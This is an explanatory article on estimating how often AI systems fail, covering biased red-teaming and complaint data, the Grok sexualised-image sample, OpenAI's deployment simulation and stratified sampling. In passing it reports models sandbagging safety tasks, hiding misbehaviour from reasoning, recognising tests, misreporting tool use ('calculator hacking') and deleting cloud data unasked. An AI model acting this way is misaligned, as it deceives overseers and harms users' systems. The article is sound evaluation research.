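A red-teamer's job is to find failures, so a high selection ratio is expected. The kinds of failures they find are also biased, though less obviously. Suppose a contest pays $50 for every accepted failure. If it takes ten minutes to get an insult from a model and five hours to get a working plan for a cyberattack, a red-teamer can earn $1,500 from insults in the time it takes to earn $50 from the plan. The organiser would have to pay 30 times as much for the plan to make it equally worthwhile, and more if the search might fail.

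A time limit has a similar effect even when nobody is paid. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, participants in a public red-teaming contest had 50 minutes each. A failure that takes an hour of conversation to bring out has almost no chance of appearing in such a contest, even if it happens often to people who talk to the model for longer.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published exercises and found that they differed widely in purpose, participants, resources and what the organisers disclosed. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a missing kind of failure is rare or the participants had little reason to look for it. The results also depend on who takes part. In an early Anthropic exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), about 50 of some 300 participants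 made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the resulting collection mostly reflects the habits of those 50.

Prizes can attract far more effort. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. The 60,000 figure overstates the number of separate weaknesses, because the researchers found that an attack that worked on one model or task often worked on others, and contestants had every reason to reuse a winning attack.

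Each find is still valuable, because one reproduced failure proves that the failure is possible. But how the failures were found affects what a developer should conclude from them as a whole. Counting distinct methods of attack is more informative than counting successes. An organiser worried about failures that are slow and difficult to find has to pay for search time, whether or not the search succeeds.

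### The failures users can see

Users report a failure only if they notice it and think reporting it is worth the trouble. Both steps make visible failures more likely to be reported. Anyone can see that an assistant has refused a harmless request or replied in the wrong language, but recognising a wrong date or an invented legal case usually takes the knowledge that the user was asking for.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested how far the look of an answer gives a mistake away. They audited the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and lets outside developers use. From its replies to factual questions, including some with a false premise, they took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were correct and 2,161 were wrong. (The questions came from benchmarks, so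 that isn't an error rate for Apple's customers.)

They then measured 15 things a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words and the model's stated confidence, and trained a simple classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.55. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more flexible classifier reached 0.57. The stated confidence was nearly useless because it averaged almost 99 whether the model was right or wrong.

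The same audit found two opposite faults that user complaints would reflect very differently. The model refused 18% of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text, and it gave a confident made-up answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. Users would notice nearly all the refusals but miss most of the made-up answers, unless they already knew that the premise was false.

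Suppose a service produces 1,000 needless refusals and 4,000 convincing errors in a week. Users notice 90% of the refusals and 5% of the errors, and report one in 100 of the failures they notice. The company receives about nine complaints about refusals and two about errors. Refusals are a fifth of the failures but about four-fifths of the complaints. A team that worked from the complaints might well make the model more willing to answer, which would probably add errors.

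This bias also distorts comparisons between models. The same kind of classifier scored 0.64 on Ministral, another small model that Pandey and colleagues tested, so Ministral's mistakes are somewhat easier to spot. If both models made the same number of mistakes, users would probably complain more about Ministral.

The study didn't observe any real users, and its 15 features don't capture meaning. A doctor reading a medical answer can judge more than its length. But many people don't check answers closely. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Readers can detect faulty sourcing, the most common problem in the broadcasters' test, only by opening the links.

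Ratings and software that searches conversations for signs of dissatisfaction have the same weakness, because both track whether the user was pleased, and a confident wrong answer can please. Transcripts that people share online are selected even more heavily. Someone who wants a funny or alarming exchange can retry a prompt until the model produces one, leave out the instructions that came before it, and post only the best part. People also share answers that impressed them, so the bias doesn't always make the model look bad. They rarely share ordinary answers, whether good or slightly wrong.

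Unlike planned tests, complaints come from real use and can concern problems no tester had thought of. An auditor can use them to decide what to look for, but a small number of complaints about a fault isn't evidence that the fault is rare.

### The dispute over anecdotes

Striking transcripts play a large part in the debate about *scheming*, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that scheming researchers risk doing the same.

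In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Admirers took this for a new compound word, but Washoe may have been signing about the water and then about the bird. To tell which, we would need to know how often Washoe put together two signs that made no sense. Similarly, a transcript in which a model deceives someone is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how many transcripts they read, how many scenarios they tried before that one, and what the model does in a similar scenario that gives it no reason to deceive.

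The usual reply is that striking cases help researchers decide what to measure next. Nobody would have thought to count some behaviours without first seeing an example. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes using red-teaming to identify failures and then field testing to determine how common they are in regular use.

The two positions are compatible because the objection is to drawing conclusions about a model's tendencies from anecdotes, not to collecting them. The remaining disagreement is about what people may say about those tendencies before anyone has counted how often the behavior occurs.

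Scheming is also harder to count than most failures. A judge can usually tell whether an answer gives the wrong date, but has to infer whether a false statement was deliberate deception or a mistake. Random sampling wouldn't settle that question. Comparing scenarios that differ only in whether the model has something to gain would help more, and Summerfield and colleagues ask for controls of this kind.

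### A random sample of Grok's images

The reply works best when the failure is easy to see and the outputs are public, as they were in January 2026. Users of X had begun asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the altered images in public replies. Victims protested and pointed to appalling examples, but nobody outside the company knew whether such images were a small part of Grok's output or most of it.

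A campaign group then drew a random sample, which critics rarely do. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Independent, the group sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualised. The group also found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children.

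Because the sample was random, each sampled image stands for about 231 others, which gives about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The margin of error from sampling is under one percentage point for the 65% figure. It is proportionally wider for the images of children, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because the sample contained only 101 of them. Neither margin allows for mistakes in classifying the images, such as misjudging someone's age.

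Two other groups made estimates at about the same time. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, used 20,000 images collected without filtering by content, and didn't claim that they represented anything beyond the collection. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an article in *The New York Times*, used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images and another to decide which of those were sexual.

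| Source | Dates | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | at least 41% |

The shares differ by up to 24 points, but much of that probably comes from what each group counted. About 81% of the images in Bouchaud's 53% showed women. Those images make up 43% of the total, close to the *Times*'s 41%. The newspaper also meant its figure to be conservative. How the images were judged is harder to rule out as a cause. Bouchaud used an AI model as the judge and checked 100 images by hand, which is enough to reveal a large error but not one of five points.

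*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), shows why it is useful to start from an unfiltered set. It analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned images of women and that 98% of those were sexualised. Because the set was filtered to requests for abusive images, these figures help to show who was targeted, but not how much of Grok's output was abusive.

Even the random sample represents only the days it came from. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, after X restricted the feature. The update also notes that people could still make far more explicit images in Grok's own app and on its website. Those outputs are private, so no outsider could sample them.

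Researchers can't always collect outputs, even when they are public. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the research of AlgorithmWatch, another research group, which was studying sexualised images on the platform more broadly. X had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for collecting data from the platform earlier. A court dismissed the case, but the appeal was still pending when the Center published its sample, according to Conger and colleagues.

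## Define the population and test on real use

The random sample of Grok's images covered only public posts from 11 days. Before drawing a sample, an auditor should set limits like these by writing down exactly which outputs the conclusion will cover. An audit of ChatGPT, for example, might cover every reply it gave to adults on its consumer plans, in any language, from 1 to 31 March, after the safety filters had run.

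Changing any part of that definition can change the failure rate. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on challenging prompts for the model without the safeguards it has in ChatGPT. This is a reasonable way to test the model's training, but ChatGPT's filters might have stopped some of the failing replies before anyone saw them. The choice of users matters too, because OpenAI restricts sexual content and gore further for people it believes are under 18. A rate from adults' conversations may therefore be wrong for teenagers.

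A failure rate measured in March could be a poor guide to April. Williams and colleagues tracked ChatGPT's failure rates week by week and found that, for the typical category, the rate changed more between weeks under a single model than when a new model replaced the old one. OpenAI was also adjusting the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, which may account for some of the change.

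A failure rate for all languages together can hide a serious problem in one of them. If a model fails in 10% of its replies in one language and 0.1% in every other language, and the first language makes up 1% of all replies, the overall failure rate is only about 0.2%. An auditor who cares about that language should treat it as a separate population and sample enough replies from it to estimate its failure rate.

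### Replies, conversations or users

The definition also has to specify what counts as one output. Suppose 100 people each have two conversations in a week, and the assistant gives five replies in each conversation. Of the 1,000 replies, 20 are failures. The table compares two ways those 20 failures could be distributed.

| What the auditor counts | Each failure reaches a different person | The failures fill four conversations that belong to two people |
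|---|---|---|
| Replies that fail | 2% | 2% |
| Conversations with a failure | 10% | 2% |
| Users who meet a failure | 20% | 2% |

The rate per reply is the same in both columns, so an auditor can't tell from it whether a fifth of the users had a bad experience or only two people did. To convert one kind of rate into another, the auditor has to know how the failures cluster. In real use, for example, GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's harassment policy in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies. If every reply independently carried that risk, someone who received 500 replies would have a 27% chance of seeing at least one failure. For most people the real chance is probably much lower, because a model is more likely to write abuse for users who ask for it.

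The unit also affects how to draw the sample. A uniform draw of replies gives a conversation with 50 replies 50 times the weight of a conversation with one, while a uniform draw of conversations weights them equally. Williams and colleagues drew users' messages uniformly. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI drew conversations uniformly and had the new model rewrite the last reply. If a model tends to go wrong late in long conversations, these two methods will give different failure rates from the same log.

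Even a single system card can mix units. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its standard tests for harmful content check the final reply, but it scores every reply in simulated conversations about mental health. For an agent, the natural unit is usually the whole task. If an agent takes 200 steps and one of them deletes the customer's database, the failure rate is 0.5% by step and 100% by task.

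### What the frame leaves out

After defining the population, the auditor can compare it with the sampling frame to find gaps. The ChatGPT log that Williams and colleagues used had several. The second column below lists failures that could be more common in each gap. These are guesses, since the study did not measure them.

| Left out of the frame | Failures that could be more common there |
|---|---|
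| Enterprise accounts | Mistakes in contracts, accounts and other long workplace documents |
| Requests from outside software (the API) | Bad behaviour that another company's instructions bring out, for example in a companion app |
| Temporary chats | Bad answers on subjects people want no record of |
| Conversations with file attachments | Misread files, and hidden instructions that an attacker has planted in them |
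| Users who withheld their data | Bad advice on confidential matters, such as an illness or a lawsuit |
| The coding agent Codex | Destructive actions during long tasks |

The damage a gap can do depends on its size and on how different the missing outputs are. If they make up a share w of the population, then

**population rate = (1 − w) × rate inside the frame + w × rate outside it**

Suppose the sampling frame covers 70% of replies, and 0.1% of those are failures. If 1% of the remaining replies are failures, the rate across all replies is 0.37%, nearly four times the rate in the frame. If the remaining replies also fail at 0.1%, leaving them out doesn't bias the estimate. A larger sample from the same frame can't distinguish these cases, but even a small sample of the missing replies could. An auditor who can't get one should limit the claim to outputs in the frame.

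Frames also change between audits. When OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, it described the exclusion as covering all multimodal conversations, which include material such as images as well as text. People increasingly show assistants photographs of rashes, receipts and homework, so a frame of text-only chats may cover a shrinking share of the product's use.

### How deployment simulation works

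Before a new model is released, there is no log of its replies to sample. Developers have mostly relied on prompts written by staff or on real prompts that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues tested *deployment simulation*, which instead uses real conversations from the model already in use. Their 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and cover four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

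The method has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. What remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a copy of the product's normal environment.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
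4. Add anything important to the list of categories, freeze the judge's instructions for each one, and count the failures. The share of simulated replies that fail is the forecast for real use.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same judge on real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

The uniform draw in the first step keeps the selection ratio at 1 within the frame. It also means nobody has to guess in advance which topics will cause trouble, as they would when writing prompts.

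Freezing the judge's instructions matters because a stricter judge would find more failures even if the model had not changed. The rest of the set-up needs to stay fixed too. OpenAI used this method to forecast GPT-5.5's failure rates, including the harassment rate of about one turn in 1,800. It then changed the simulation so much that, according to the GPT-5.6 card, it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened after release. The forecasts therefore remain unchecked, though OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

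The simulation covers only one reply at a time. The prefix contains the old model's earlier replies, and the user never responds to the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may not hold for a new model that changes how people use the product, since old conversations can't contain requests that nobody had yet thought to make.

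### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common with the new model. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Both percentages come from only 13 cases. The middle row of the table leaves out extremism, on which the challenging prompts could not show a change.

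| Cases compared | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, however small | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation does better in every row, though by a smaller margin in the last two. Most of the cases are also retrospective. The team fixed its forecasts before seeing the real rates only for GPT-5.4, which supplied four of the 13 cases. The simulation was right on all four, and the challenging prompts were right on two.

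Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, which is impressive for failures that occur a few dozen times in 100,000 replies.

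Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team registered the hypothesis that the simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so "no change" was a strong guess. The simulation was closer than that guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI reasonably argues that the categories with large changes are the ones a developer most needs to get right. However, nobody knows before release which categories those will be, so a developer can't use the simulation for them and the old rates for the rest. But someone who always forecasts no change will never warn that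 a new model is worse.

With only one blind test to go on, a developer should run both forecasts and look hardest at the categories where they disagree.

The simulation did better in the registered comparison with the challenging prompts. For each category, the team used the three earlier models to fit a relationship between the score on those prompts and the real rate, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation beat this forecast in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team doesn't treat the result as confirmatory, because it had to correct an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the real rates. An earlier version of the simulation, with forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release, gave a weaker result (p = 0.13).

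The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

Williams and colleagues traced errors like this by running the simulation a second way. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A perfect copy of the product should reproduce the real rate there, so any gap had to come from the copy. They then compared those results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 prefixes to isolate the effect of using out-of-date conversations. The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been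 about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a copy more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. In the GPT-5.6 card, the median error from the copy had fallen to 1.2-fold.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit would have found it before release, but the team established this only afterwards, and it is only one example, of a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations, the team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

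OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Finding failures this rare still takes red-teaming or a weighted sample.

### Whether models recognise the test

Unlike invented conversations, real ones also don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which would make the measured failure rate too low even if the topics were representative.

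Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 98.9–100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% from real conversations and 5.1% from simulated ones. The evaluations included coding problems, mathematics exams and scenarios meant to tempt a model into deception. They were often recognizable from their format, such as a request to save the answer in solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

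(OpenAI's challenging prompts were not among these evaluations. They also come from real conversations, so they may be just as hard to recognise.)

A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it during the task, so a second measure was how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment. This happened in 1.2–26.8% of runs on the alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

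The advantage is harder to keep when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to outside tools, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat them on live systems. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In an experiment with about 120,000 of its employees' Codex tasks, a judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

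OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal Codex tasks for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, and the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

This complicates the main result, which is that Astra took 34 actions serious enough that a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while Sol took 73. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion. But a model may be suspicious without writing it down, and according to the same card, Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Transformer, an online publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI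 and co-wrote the simulation paper, as "very worried" that Astra is deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks.

The data covered only OpenAI employees' own coding tasks, and only those that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI says the results are more useful as a signal about internal risk than as a measure of safety for customers.

### A public substitute for private logs

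Outsiders can't run this simulation on ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can run it on WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations. To test this, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had recent models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. They report that the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

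*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the users and conversations in a public chat log. People used the service between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have their chats published, which probably discouraged them from discussing private subjects. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

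Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll had to allow an error of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of the WildChat forecasts. An outside auditor who finds a rate of 20 in 100,000 on WildChat should therefore treat anything from about 2 to 220 in 100,000 as possible in real use. That range is narrow enough to tell a very common failure from a very rare one, but too wide to check a company's claim that it has halved a rate.

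Forecasts were worst for six categories related to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They also give a mean error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, so they must have calculated the two figures on different scales. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size. They tested the forecasts against ordinary ChatGPT use, which contains far less agentic work than Codex does, so WildChat could well be a worse guide to a real coding agent.

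A model's reasoning helps a judge tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders also can't usually see it. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the mean error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public log lets anyone test rival companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers and 10,000 prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing long scenarios that provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that everyday failures predict dangerous ones or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday failures.

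They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. More importantly, they could compare WildChat with real use only for their own company's models. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so it may be less representative of conversations with Claude or Gemini. Other developers could settle this by running the same comparison on their own logs and publishing the errors.

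### When the system chooses among its own outputs

A random sample can still mislead if the auditor draws it from the wrong stage of the system. Some AI systems produce many candidate outputs, score them and use only the highest-scoring ones. The failure rate among all the candidates may be very different from the rate among those the system uses.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, analyse this for models that help scientists and engineers choose designs. Testing a design properly is expensive, so a cheap model predicts how good each one is, and the search picks the design with the highest prediction. Suppose the model badly overrates a share p of all designs. A search that looks for the highest prediction is drawn to exactly those designs. If it chooses from N candidates, the chance that it picks an overrated one can be as high as

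**1 − (1 − p)^N**

which is the chance that the pool contains at least one. With p at 1% and 100 candidates, it is 63%.

That is the worst case, and selection can also work in the auditor's favour. Ma and Zhao trained two models by the same recipe for the same task. In checks on random designs, one overrated 24.7% and the other 25.2%. When each model chose from pools of 1,000, the first never picked an overrated design and the second always did. The first model's errors were on designs it ranked low, so they didn't affect its picks. Error rates on a random sample of designs, however large, would not have separated the two models.

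Ma and Zhao propose repeating the whole process, letting the model choose from a fresh pool each time, and checking only the designs it chooses. This is more accurate and takes far fewer checks. To show that at most 1% of chosen designs are overrated, an auditor needs about 300 checks that find no overrated designs, which matches the rule of three. To guarantee the same thing by checking random designs from pools of 100, the auditor would have to show that the model overrates at most one design in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 such checks.

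Their experiments didn't involve chatbots, so these effect sizes don't carry over. But the reasoning applies to any assistant that writes several drafts and shows the user the one a scoring model rates highest. If 1% of drafts contain a made-up claim stated confidently, and the scoring model always rates those drafts highest, then with ten drafts per question nearly 10% of the replies users see will contain one. If the scoring model reliably rates such drafts lower, almost none will. An auditor who wants to know what users receive should therefore sample the replies the system showed them, and a deployment simulation should include the scoring step.

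Ma and Zhao also treat a passed audit as invalid once someone retrains the model or the candidates change. For an assistant of this kind, the developer would need to audit the displayed replies again after replacing the scoring model, even if the model that writes the drafts stayed the same.

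## Draw the sample and weight the results

Once the auditor has a suitable frame, somebody has to decide which outputs in it to review. One made-up log is enough to compare the main ways of doing this. It holds 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are failures, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. An automatic screen has flagged 10,000 outputs as suspicious, and 500 of the failures are among them. The other 500 are among the 990,000 outputs the screen passed. The auditor can see which outputs are flagged but not which ones are failures, and can afford to review 2,000. (Assume the reviewers judge every output correctly.)

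### Simple random sampling

The auditor numbers every output and has a computer draw 2,000 different numbers at random, which gives each output a 1-in-500 chance of being reviewed. The estimate is the share of failures among the reviewed outputs, with no weights needed because the chances are equal.

On average this sample contains 2 failures. The *standard error*, the typical gap between estimate and truth that comes from the luck of the draw, is

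**√(p(1 − p)/n)**

When p is 0.1% and n is 2,000, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, or about 70% of the rate itself. About 14% of such samples contain no failures. Another 14% contain four or more, which gives an estimate at least twice the true rate.

The method doesn't require the auditor to assume where the failures are, so the auditor can reuse the sample for questions nobody had thought of when it was drawn. The sample becomes biased if reviewers replace outputs that are hard to judge with easier ones.

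### Picking by eye is not random sampling

A reviewer might scroll through the log and pick records by hand, without any deliberate pattern, instead of having a computer draw the sample. Financial auditors call this *haphazard selection* and hope the result resembles a random sample. Statisticians were already warning in the 1950s that it might not, and some experts advised auditors to compensate by examining up to twice as many records.

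Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001), in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population*, tested that advice on 142 people, who each picked haphazard samples from two collections of records. Some kinds of record turned up too often, and larger samples made no statistically significant difference in one collection and only a minor one in the other. The researchers' summary in the Journal of Accountancy, *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001), adds that the participants were final-year accounting students, that the collections were simulated inventory bins and vouchers, and that an item's size and location influenced whether people picked it.

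*Haphazard Sampling* (2013) describes three later experiments in which people picked entries from lists, which are more like AI logs than shelves of bins are. Their samples again differed from random ones in several ways. The researchers had expected this because people save themselves effort, people try to get a varied selection, and some entries look different from others. All three could easily affect someone scrolling through conversations. A reviewer may skip long replies because they take effort, and one who wants variety will pick too many unusual conversations.

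Weighting can't correct a haphazard sample, because nobody knows what chance each output had of being selected. A computer can draw a random sample in a few seconds, so there is little reason to use a haphazard one.

### Stratified sampling

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the frame into groups, called strata, before reviewing anything, and draws a separate random sample from each. The strata might be languages, products or, in the example, flagged and unflagged outputs. The estimate adds up the failure rates of the strata, each multiplied by the stratum's share of the frame:

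**estimated rate = Σ (N_h/N) × p_h**

Here N_h is the number of outputs in stratum h, N is the number in the whole frame, and p_h is the share of failures among the outputs reviewed from that stratum.

Suppose the auditor reviews 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged outputs. The flagged ones contain about 50 failures and the unflagged ones about half a failure on average. An auditor who pools the results will report 50.5 failures in 2,000 outputs, or 2.5%, which is about 25 times the true rate. In the terms used earlier, the selection ratio is about 26. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05%, or about 0.1%. With these weights, each reviewed flagged output represents 10 outputs in the log, and each reviewed unflagged output represents 990.

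The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it is no more precise than the one from a simple random sample that found 2 failures. The variance (the square of the standard error) is

**variance = Σ (N_h/N)² × S_h²/n_h**

where n_h is the number of reviews in the stratum and S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the *spread* of its results, calculated from the true rate. (This leaves out a small correction for not drawing the same output twice.) The flagged stratum contributes 0.01² × 0.0475/1,000, or about 0.000000005. The unflagged one contributes about 0.000000495, which is 99% of the total. The standard error comes to 0.07 percentage points again. Half of the failures are unflagged, and the auditor has halved the number of reviews that could find them, so the gain in one stratum cancels the loss in the other.

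Individual results can also be worse than that standard error suggests. In about 60% of these audits, the 1,000 unflagged outputs contain no failures, and the estimate is close to 0.05%. If they contain one, it counts as 990 failures and the estimate rises to about 0.15%. The estimates average 0.1% over many audits, but hardly any single audit reports a figure near that. When the unflagged sample contains no failures, an auditor who puts that zero into the variance formula will report a standard error of 0.007 percentage points, which is ten times too small. The rule of three is safer because it allows for a failure rate of up to 0.3% among the unflagged outputs.

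### Choosing how many to review in each stratum

The equal split gives too many reviews to the flagged outputs. The allocation that minimises the variance for a fixed number of reviews is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934:

**n_h proportional to N_h × S_h**

A stratum gets more reviews if it is larger or its results vary more. In the example, N_h × S_h is 10,000 × 0.218, or about 2,180, for the flagged outputs and 990,000 × 0.0225, or about 22,240, for the unflagged ones. The flagged stratum therefore gets about 9% of the 2,000 reviews. The last row of the table assumes a better screen, which also flags 10,000 outputs but catches 950 of the 1,000 failures.

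| Design | Flagged outputs reviewed | Unflagged outputs reviewed | Failures found, on average | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 | about 1,980 | 2 | 0.071 |
| Equal split, weighted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.071 |
| Neyman | 178 | 1,822 | 10 | 0.055 |
| Neyman, better screen | 588 | 1,412 | 56 | 0.022 |

The equal split finds five times as many failures as Neyman allocation with the same screen, but it measures the failure rate less precisely. Reviewing only flagged outputs would find the most failures with that screen, about 100, but auditors would learn nothing about the half of the failures that the screen missed. Either design is better than Neyman allocation for an engineer who needs examples to fix, but not for someone who has to publish a rate.

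Improving the screen helps far more than reallocating the reviews. A simple random sample would need about 3,350 reviews to match the third row and about 20,000 to match the last.

The auditor needs each stratum's spread in advance but can only guess it, for example from an earlier audit. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the auditor allocated the reviews as though the screen caught 950 failures when it caught 500, the standard error would be 0.060 points, still smaller than a simple random sample's. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any strata and any allocation, provided the auditor draws at random within each stratum and reviews at least one output from each.

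Bad guesses about how much verdicts will vary can still erase the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used software's scores of the outputs to allocate 250 human labels. In one stratum the scores were nearly perfect, which implied that human verdicts would hardly vary, so the allocation rule cut its quota from 25 labels to five. But the verdicts did vary, and the stratum still contributed a good deal of uncertainty.

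Gains can also be small even when the information is good. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) covers a setup in which a language model rates every output and people check a sample. When the model's ratings tracked people's closely in one stratum (an R² of 0.8) and poorly in another (0.1), using different sampling rates in the two cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. That reduction is worthwhile if each review takes an expert an hour, but an auditor whose reviews are quick might prefer the simplicity of giving every output an equal chance of selection.

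### Sampling whole conversations or users

Reviewers often have to read a whole conversation to judge one reply. In *cluster sampling*, the auditor draws conversations or users at random and reviews all the replies in each. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures found divided by the number of replies reviewed.

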